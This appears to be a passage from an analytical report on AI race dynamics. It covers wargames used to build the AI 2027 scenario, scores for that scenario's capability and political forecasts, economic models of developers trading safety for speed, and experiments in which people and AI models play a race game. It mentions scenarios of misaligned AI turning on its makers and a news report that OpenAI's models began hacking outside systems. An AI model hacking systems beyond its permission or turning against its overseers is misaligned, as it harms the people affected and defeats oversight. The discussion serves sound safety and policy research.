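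About 25 games helped to shape *AI 2027*. A journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI joined one of the AI Futures Project's games, which Kokotajlo ran at a conference in Berkeley. Many attendees already expected human-level AI soon, and there were fewer committed sceptics. Players may act out what they already expect, so someone who fears that a president will ignore warnings may play the president that way. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* said that the project's game took more than six hours, and wished that its outcomes depended less on quick decisions by the person running it. If that person has to decide on the spot whether an alignment technique works, their opinion about the technical problem affects the result.

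Another player described a version that began with American leaders who were much more capable and worried than the organisers expect, and who lead an international agreement to pause. The organisers assumed good government in that version, just as they assume poor government in other games. Being able to change the starting assumptions is useful for exploring a plan, and it shows how much the organisers decide before play begins.

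Other groups have borrowed the format. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes running the *AI 2027* exercise once unchanged and then adapting it to animal welfare. The organisers invited people who might influence the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise, which should make their moves more realistic. A game for the *Contrary Research Retreat* reused the name OpenBrain and defined what counted as winning for each team. China's team has to close the gap in computing power and achieve strategic autonomy. The leading laboratory has to stay at the frontier, ship products, avoid nationalisation and avoid building something it cannot control. China's stated goals don't include control, so a China team that neglects safety in this game is still pursuing the goals it was given.

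The research organisation RAND uses a narrower design. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of an exercise in which participants play senior American national security officials who must recommend a response to a fixed crisis. RAND has run a second crisis four times in the same format. The organisers choose the crisis, so the exercise cannot show that anything like it will happen. The players decide what to recommend, and repeating the crisis with the same opening helps to separate the effect of the situation from the habits of one group. But the players are all on the same side, which limits what the exercise can show about rivals.

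Games and scenarios also influence each other. The AI Futures Project used games to write *AI 2027*, and people now play games set in its world. Players who have read the story already know what OpenBrain does in it.

### How the capability forecasts have done

Lifland and Kokotajlo score a scenario by checking whether events are heading in roughly the direction it described, then estimating how fast they are moving compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half speed. Their February 2026 figure of 65% came from only 15 measurable predictions, seven of them about computing power. To keep computing power from dominating the result, they averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%.

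The accuracy of individual forecasts varied a good deal. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario's forecast was that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note that, as of July 2026, a preliminary analysis put progress at about 75% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the increase may come from a change in what they measured. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, but they also removed predictions about computing power for late 2025, most of which had been close to schedule.

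The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, and pointed out that AI's contribution to research speed was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This was a serious objection, because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development.

The objection has looked weaker since November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, which is why they think this part of the story, previously far behind, is now running five months early. The most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had put the probability of that result below 4%. However, the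 new estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

The forecasters have also revised their dates quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had been late 2029. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved it to mid-2028 in the spring, and by August it was November 2027. Halstead's median was then January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. By November the whole group expected an AI better than the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers chose to slow down substantially. Forecasts that move by about two years in under a year need wide margins of error, even when good evidence prompts the change.

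*AI 2027* has done well compared with other people's forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to 18. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

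Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But his verdict on overall pace is not an independent check, because it relies on the AI Futures Project's own figure of 70–90%.

Forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cautions against reading too much into such overshooting. Some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they distrust benchmarks as a guide to it, and they might still predict benchmark scores accurately.

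*What 2026 looks like* has a longer track record. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions and found 19 fully correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous and 7 wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 of 9 predictions fully correct for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The record is still impressive for a story written in 2021, but the decline suggests caution about the last and most important months of *AI 2027*, which were furthest from the time of writing.

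### How the political forecasts have done

These scores provide little evidence about governments. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its timeline forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the group had not made this clear before, and that its published materials implied the forecasts were adjusted for slowdowns when some members were not making that adjustment. An accurate date for automated coding therefore would not confirm anything about how presidents or executives behave.

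The scenarios make only a few checkable predictions about states, companies and the public, and these have done worse.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Lead of 0–2 months | Wrong, the race is closer |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Wrong so far |
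| *AI 2027*: China's best models are about six months behind | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap | About right |
| *AI 2027*: leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Its writers doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve this rating | Probably wrong |
| *AI 2027*: AI becomes much more prominent to the public | The chosen survey shows no change | Wrong on that measure |
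| *What 2026 looks like*: United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 | Right event, wrong date |
| *What 2026 looks like*: AI-generated propaganda rises sharply | The rise did not materialise | Wrong |
| *Situational Awareness*: openly available models fade | They did not | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*: theft of a model, vote to continue, refusal of a treaty | Due in 2027 | Not yet testable |

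The two verdicts on chips and propaganda come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and the one on open models comes from *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). The scorecard graded eight of Aschenbrenner's major predictions and found three on track, four still open or too early to judge, and one, about open models, clearly wrong. That mistake matters because Aschenbrenner wanted the free world to win the race and keep its lead, and a lead is harder to keep if anyone can download a model close to the best one.

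Some entries in the table are debatable. The AI Futures Project thinks it may have chosen a poor measure of public attention, since AI seems more prominent than it was a year ago. It also says the companies' security might look better if judged only on how well they protect model weights. The mistakes also have mixed implications for the argument about institutions, because the American race is closer than the story assumed, which suggests more competitive pressure, but China is less mobilised, which suggests less. With leads of zero to two months, Veld's variant, in which two American rivals are a month behind OpenBrain, now looks like the better starting point.

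The main decisions in the plot, from the theft of Agent-2 to the refusal of a treaty, do not come until 2027, so nobody can yet score whether officials in those positions would act as the story describes. The table mostly scores forecasts about the background conditions for those decisions.

Waiting will solve only part of this problem. The claim that better institutions would produce a better outcome is conditional. It compares the results of two possible committee votes, only one of which can happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), by a blogger who helped rewrite *AI 2027*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. A forecaster with an excellent record on when models will improve might have no record on what a pause would achieve. Evidence about conditional claims has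 to come from smaller, more frequent decisions, such as delayed releases and broken commitments, where people in similar positions have chosen differently.

### Ten likely steps

Detailed stories tend to feel likelier than they are, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Each extra detail makes an account easier to picture but also adds another way for it to be wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the team accepted this trade-off to offer specific hypotheses that others could dispute. He put the chance of the particular goals they gave the AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also said that stories make the subject feel more pressing and that Scott Alexander's rewriting made this one much more engaging, which are good reasons to write a story but not evidence that it is accurate.

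Ten steps with an 80% chance each have only about an 11% chance of all happening, if they are independent or if each 80% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance can be much higher if someone has judged each step separately and the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that governments will leave AI companies alone, in which case each step has a 95% chance. Otherwise governments are alert, and each step has a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 45%, because a hands-off government makes every step more likely. The steps in *AI 2027* seem linked in this way, since a company that resists security measures would probably also dismiss a worrying memo.

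When the steps are linked, a single failure is more damaging to the scenario. In the same example, if the first step does not happen, the chance that governments are alert rises from 25% to 81%, and the chance of the next step falls from 80% to 46%. Anyone who defends the scenario by arguing that its steps are correlated, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied, should therefore take the misses in the table more seriously, especially the one about China.

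Another reply, which does not depend on correlation, is that a bad outcome rarely needs every detail. If the ten steps are independent and the ending would still happen if any two failed, its chance is about 68%. For instance, even if Agent-2 were never stolen, an American rival could still put pressure on OpenBrain. The number of steps a scenario can do without is a matter of judgement, and a sceptic can answer that some, such as misalignment itself, are essential. Arguments about a scenario's plausibility are more productive when they concern those steps, because the rest of the case can still hold if a date or company is wrong.

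### Stories that might help to cause a race

Axios reports that even some people who think developers can build powerful AI safely worry that seeing its development as a race will push companies towards dangerous choices. If they are right, scenarios about racing could contribute to the racing they describe. This is plausible because competitive pressure depends partly on what people believe about their rivals. For example, two rival executives might each be willing to pause only if they thought the other more likely than not to do the same. A widely read story in which rivals never pause might lower both their estimates from 60% to 40%. Both would then carry on, and each would see the other's behaviour as confirmation.

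*AI 2027* was written partly to influence people, so the concern that it could encourage racing has to be taken seriously. In its race ending everyone loses, including the side that was ahead, so a reader who accepts the whole story has no reason to race. But a reader who believes that a lead of a few months could decide who controls the future, and doubts that the AI would turn on its makers, will find a strong argument for going faster. Aschenbrenner took the control problem seriously and still concluded that the free world had to win.

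How readers have reacted is much harder to establish, because companies were competing over AI long before April 2025, and money and national rivalry would give them reasons to hurry even if nobody had written a scenario. Surveying officials before and after they read a scenario, and comparing them with a second group who read a story about cooperation, would give better evidence than either side's intuition.

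A scenario's influence also complicates scoring, because a warning can prevent what it describes. If governments read *AI 2027* and then agree on limits, its predictions about them will fail and be scored as errors. It would be very difficult to tell whether the scenario had changed what governments did or had underestimated their good sense from the start.

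## Why rival developers go faster than they would by agreement

Some heads of leading AI companies say they would slow down if everyone else did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and asks why coordination should be hard if both sides want the same thing.

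Economists study this question with simplified mathematical models whose assumptions are explicit, though the models cannot predict what a particular executive will do. A reader can see which assumptions produce a race, and can compare the race with what the same companies would choose under a common rule. A scenario such as *AI 2027* relies instead on its writers' judgement, which is harder to check.

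### A race with one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

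The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping safety precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to a tenth of the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 0.5, that advantage is larger than the whole gap.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

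Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of real researchers, who know their resources but not how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is the extra chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Setting the two equal gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least as large as en.

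If each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's, in equilibrium it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise. Since they seldom win, the added danger reduces their expected payoff only slightly.

If every team knows every team's capability, only the top two matter. Let Δ be the capability gap between them and s the leader's level of safety, which is also the probability that its project would succeed. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its probability of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because it values the leader's success at 1 − e and its own at 1. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses that level of safety, the highest at which the runner-up has no reason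 to compete, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions. Taking fewer precautions therefore adds danger without changing the order of the teams. With five teams, e = 1 and no information, each team would have a 20% chance of building a safe AI if all of them could commit to full safety, but in equilibrium each has an 8% chance. All five would gain from a common rule, but a team that followed it alone would lose the race.

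### Why information can add to the danger

Teams can be more reckless when they know more, as an example with e = 1, μ = 2 and two teams of capability 1.8 and 1.4 shows. If neither team knows anything about capabilities, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the risk is 10%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sees that its rival is only 0.4 behind and lowers its safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead, which raises the risk to 60%.

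If the weaker team's capability had been 0.6, public information would have made this race perfectly safe, because the leader would have seen that nobody was close. But safety cannot exceed 1, so races with a large lead cannot make up for the close ones, and the average is 42%.

When teams know only their own capabilities, the strong ones give up part of their advantage to take more precautions, which brings the scores closer together. In the same example, capabilities range over 2 points but scores range over only 1. A team that cuts safety slightly therefore overtakes more rivals than it would if every team took the same precautions.

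Total ignorance is always the safest case in this model, but Armstrong and colleagues find that either of the other two can be the most dangerous. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the risk is 82% if each team knows only its own capability and 73% if everything is public. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

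*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason to worry about the number of competitors. It models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number, companies race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches artificial general intelligence, presumably because a company that held back would face much the same danger from a rival. Merging companies can help in some versions of the model, as it does in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending.

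### Two reasons to hurry

In the 2013 model, each team makes one decision and the race is over. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a takeoff that lasts months or years, from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a company that moves faster reaches each new level of capability knowing less about how to control its AI. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three.

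Gan distinguishes two reasons for the three companies to go faster than they would by agreement. The first is the hazard externality. A company that speeds up endangers itself and both rivals, but counts only its own loss. If the three are worth the same, it ignores two-thirds of the damage that a catastrophe would do to the industry. The second is a contest for commercial leadership. Arriving early raises a company's chance of winning but lowers its rivals' chances by the same amount, so the industry as a whole gains nothing.

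Each force raises the amount of danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. Gan measures this danger in cumulative hazard, a scale on which a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to about 139%. If the three companies decided together, they would accept a month's delay that removed 0.25% or more, because their only cost is waiting for their money, at 3% interest a year. A company deciding alone gets only a third of the benefit, so it needs three times as much, or 0.75%. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points. A racing company therefore turns down any delay that removes less than about 8.3%, 33 times the threshold for the three together.

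The racing company's threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly interest rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half in the main case), and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
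| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but a head start wins nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A smaller prize is enough to tempt a company that ignores two-thirds of the damage. Gan averages the two figures and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

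The common rule in this model makes takeoff almost four times as long, even though it maximises only the companies' joint profits and gives no weight to deaths or losses outside the industry. A government would count those losses, but it would also count customers' benefits from better AI, which the model also omits.

The rule would also nearly halt capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. Takeoff still finishes within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, growing nearly 3,000-fold by month 69. Investors might not pay for that growth if research had nearly stopped. The version that adds at most a year is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

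### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan also assumes that three racing companies will choose to use 50% of their computing power for research, and sets the strength of the contest to the level that would explain this choice. The model is therefore not evidence that companies race.

This result requires only a moderately decisive contest. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. People who expect the first company through takeoff to win almost everything would assume a much more decisive contest. If it were twice as decisive, the companies would put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows.

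The calculation fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, as it does in *AI 2027*, because no strength of contest then makes 50% speed a stable choice. The same total danger is packed into fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and there is more reason to get through quickly. A company whose rivals chose 50% would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go at full speed. Although the model can't reproduce the assumed 50% speed in these cases, the companies still race. With the contest at its original strength and a takeoff of nine or 12 months, they go at full speed.

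The calculation also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push companies past 50%, so the contest explains nothing further. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If the chance is 25%, the model still works but the stakes are smaller. Racing then carries a 25% risk, compared with 3.8% under a common rule, and the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44%.

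The model's most important assumption is that safety research makes good use of extra time. If it taught the companies nothing, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Within this model, someone who doubts that anyone can learn to control such systems in time therefore has no reason to favour slowing down. The case for a common rule depends on how fast alignment research can progress, which is a technical question that economics cannot settle.

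More safety work helps less than it seems to when companies can still choose their own speed. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, each would respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement among six companies that covers audits but not pace.

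Having more companies compete makes matters worse in most versions of the model. Two companies would put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk, while four or five would go as fast as they could and run an 81% risk. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own danger instead, individual companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

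### One careful company, or no secrets

Without a common rule, one company might still slow down by itself. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its research to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the careful company no longer adding its own third of the danger, since by Gan's formula the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals did not respond.

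If one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down when the prize is large compared with what a company keeps if it loses, and speed up when the prize is comparatively small. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between the two, so a company considering a modest pause could not use this model to predict whether its competitors would slow down or speed up.

The three companies are also identical, so the model does not account for the objection executives raise most often, that their rivals are less careful. The invented chief executive carried on with an AI model she distrusted partly for this reason. If she were right about her rival, her own company would contribute less than a third of the danger, and stopping would reduce the total danger by less than the three-company model suggests. But a pause could also do good in ways that Gan leaves out, such as showing regulators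 that pausing is practical.

Gan's most surprising result is that if all three companies published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. They would work from the same body of knowledge, so none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry and raise the shared danger in the same proportion, so a company choosing its own pace would face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

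Real publication would fall well short of this. A company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and anything it withholds gives it a private reason to speed up. Foreign competitors would also read the findings. The catastrophe in the model is loss of control, so the calculation omits the harm people could do by misusing published methods.

The 2013 model suggests that partial openness could be worse than secrecy. If companies are exactly equal and know it, the gap Δ is zero and the leader takes no precautions. Openness makes companies more equal. In Gan's version this is harmless because whatever one company discovers reaches the others at once. But if companies shared what they had already learned and could still pull ahead by cutting corners, they would be level and have a strong incentive to cut them.

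### When companies can see each other slow down

In both of these models, companies choose once and stick to it. In practice, a company that slows down can watch its competitor and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The level of AI capability that people can handle safely rises at a steady rate, slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading company's AI is above that level, and it ends both companies' profits.

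Whether companies race depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety, with two thresholds. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and a company's profits rise by 2 for each unit of ability it gains and fall by 1 for each unit its rival gains. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains ability half a unit faster, which is worth ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and sets the lower threshold. If only one speeds up, its gain is worth ½ × 2 = 1, which sets the upper threshold.

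When the rate of disaster is below 0.5, companies do better by racing than by pacing, even if both race, and no agreement to pace will last. When the rate is above 1, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never did. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last. With a rate of 0.9 and a high discount rate, two level companies that pace together each earn 0.40 on the model's scale, about 16% more than the 0.345 they earn if they race forever. But each would lose by slowing first. A company slightly ahead that slowed down to let a determined racer catch up would earn 0.340, so it races too.

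Rivalry therefore does not always produce a race, though the 2013 model might suggest that it does. This gives some support to the sceptic's claim that self-interested companies would hold back if the danger were really serious. However, the two companies in the model know the danger and agree about it. If one believed the rate was 0.3 and the other believed it was 1.5, the optimist would race however the evidence looked to its competitor.

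Even in the equilibrium where companies pace, a leader that is already far beyond the safe level keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if it starts before the companies are far beyond that level. Faster progress in safety also makes pacing more likely, because companies then gain less by running ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can hide a new model for a fixed time before deploying it. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. A company that secretly goes at full speed builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps most of the benefit after the rival finds out. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Such transparency matters only in the middle range, because pacing fails at lower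 levels of danger and lasts at higher ones regardless of the delay.

This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two concern different things a company might learn. In the 2013 model, a company learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single final choice, so it can use the information only to judge how much it would gain by cutting corners. In the newer model, it learns what its rival is doing while both can still react, so each knows that the other will respond to any cheating. Fudenberg and Koh similarly point out, in the earlier of their two papers, that questions about who can observe whom do not arise in a race with one decision.

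Both effects could operate at once. An evaluator's report on an unreleased model might reassure a rival that the company is keeping to an agreed pace, but also reveal that the company is only weeks ahead. Without an agreement, the size of the lead could be what matters, and companies in late 2026 are very close to each other. Reporting only whether a company had kept to its limit might keep most of the benefit. None of these papers tests that idea, and it would do little good if everyone could work out from released models how close the race was.

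*Racing to Ruin* adds that trust matters as much as observation. In its model, a company that stops cannot start again. If companies see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, they stop at or before a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on. If companies learn of a stop only after a delay, racing until disaster becomes self-sustaining, because the rival may respond too late.

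Suppose next that a company suspects its rival might be the sort that never stops. If it thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it trusts its rival a great deal, two rational companies almost always stop. Between these extremes, modest improvements in monitoring might fail to help, or even do harm. Each company loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping becomes self-sustaining again only when detection is very fast. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model might also describe competition between states such as the United States and China.

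### People playing the race

These models all assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave in a similar situation. The researchers recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They analysed data from 338 people.

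In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The unsafe choice also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of the setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

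In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 units each. Each is tempted to deviate, because a player who plays unsafe just once while the other stays safe wins outright and can expect about 103 units when the maximum risk is 60%. If both always play unsafe, they also tie, but each can expect only 27 units at a maximum risk of 60% and 7 at 90%. At 10%, each can expect 61, slightly more than if both had always played safe.

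The share of unsafe choices after the first round was 56% whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90%. They had also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that people behaved differently from their original model. Its members made unsafe choices 64% of the time, significantly more than the others.

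In an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after these predictions had failed, people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had played safe in the previous round and was at an average position in the race, the odds of playing unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. The link is strong in the main analysis (p = 0.001 or 0.002, depending on the version). It is weaker in the model that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, and there it just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

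The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe. This effect is statistically significant with a control for each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, being further ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, according to the estimates. The finding that players copy their opponents is therefore better supported, and it matches the models in which a company's restraint depends on seeing restraint from its rival.

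The experiment cannot show that competition itself makes people take more risks, because every participant had a rival. It does not test the hazard externality either, since a setback affected only the winner. A simple way to add it would be to have one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. The participants were also anonymous strangers playing for small stakes, unlike the people making decisions in a boardroom, who know each other and will meet again.

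In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), AI models played the same game. The study first re-examined the human data and again found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play, which checks the method of analysis but doesn't add a new sample of people. The AI models differed widely, with rates of unsafe play well above and below the human average. Over the first five rounds, one model played unsafe 17% of the time and another 83%, compared with 56% for people.

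The effect of race position on the AI players depended on their instructions. In races with three to five players, one model told to be cautious played unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading (12% against 6%). When told to be a risk-taker, it played unsafe more often when it was leading (63% against 50%). A small model that Pham and colleagues tested separately recalled 97% of the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Anyone using AI players to simulate rival executives would need to check that the players can follow the game and that changing their instructions does not reverse the result.

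## What developers have done under competition in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, executives of frontier developers have repeatedly had to choose between speed and caution with competitors close behind. Their decisions test an assumption behind the race ending of *AI 2027*, that no leading developer will slow down while a rival is near. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

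An act of restraint counts against the assumption only if it puts the company at a disadvantage in the race. If competitors have to take the same step, no company falls behind by taking it, so it is much easier to take. A measure that a company can drop overnight is also weak evidence of how the company would behave once a competitor pulled ahead.

### Safeguards that depend on the competition

Developers have made their safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. Most of them publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will have ready before going further. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let itself relax a safeguard if another developer releases a system with the same dangerous ability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would add little to the overall risk,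 and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, a less careful competitor's conduct can still influence OpenAI's standard.

In a similar note in its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate ones, because its share of the added danger would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

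An appendix to version 3 of the policy, from 2026, requires Anthropic, when it is ahead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up its lead. Under this rule, the invented chief executive, who has a two-month lead and needs three months for the repair, would stop for two months and then restart with the repair unfinished.

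These clauses are the clearest support for the scenarios, since the companies themselves expect to give way under competition. The companies can reasonably argue that if one of them stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and that outsiders can plan around a published exception better than around a promise that the company would break. But competitors can also see from such a clause that the company will not hold back indefinitely, which gives them less reason to slow down themselves.

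Developers have also shown signs of hurry in practice. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Either competition or overconfidence would explain the conduct described in both reports.

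### From a request to a plan

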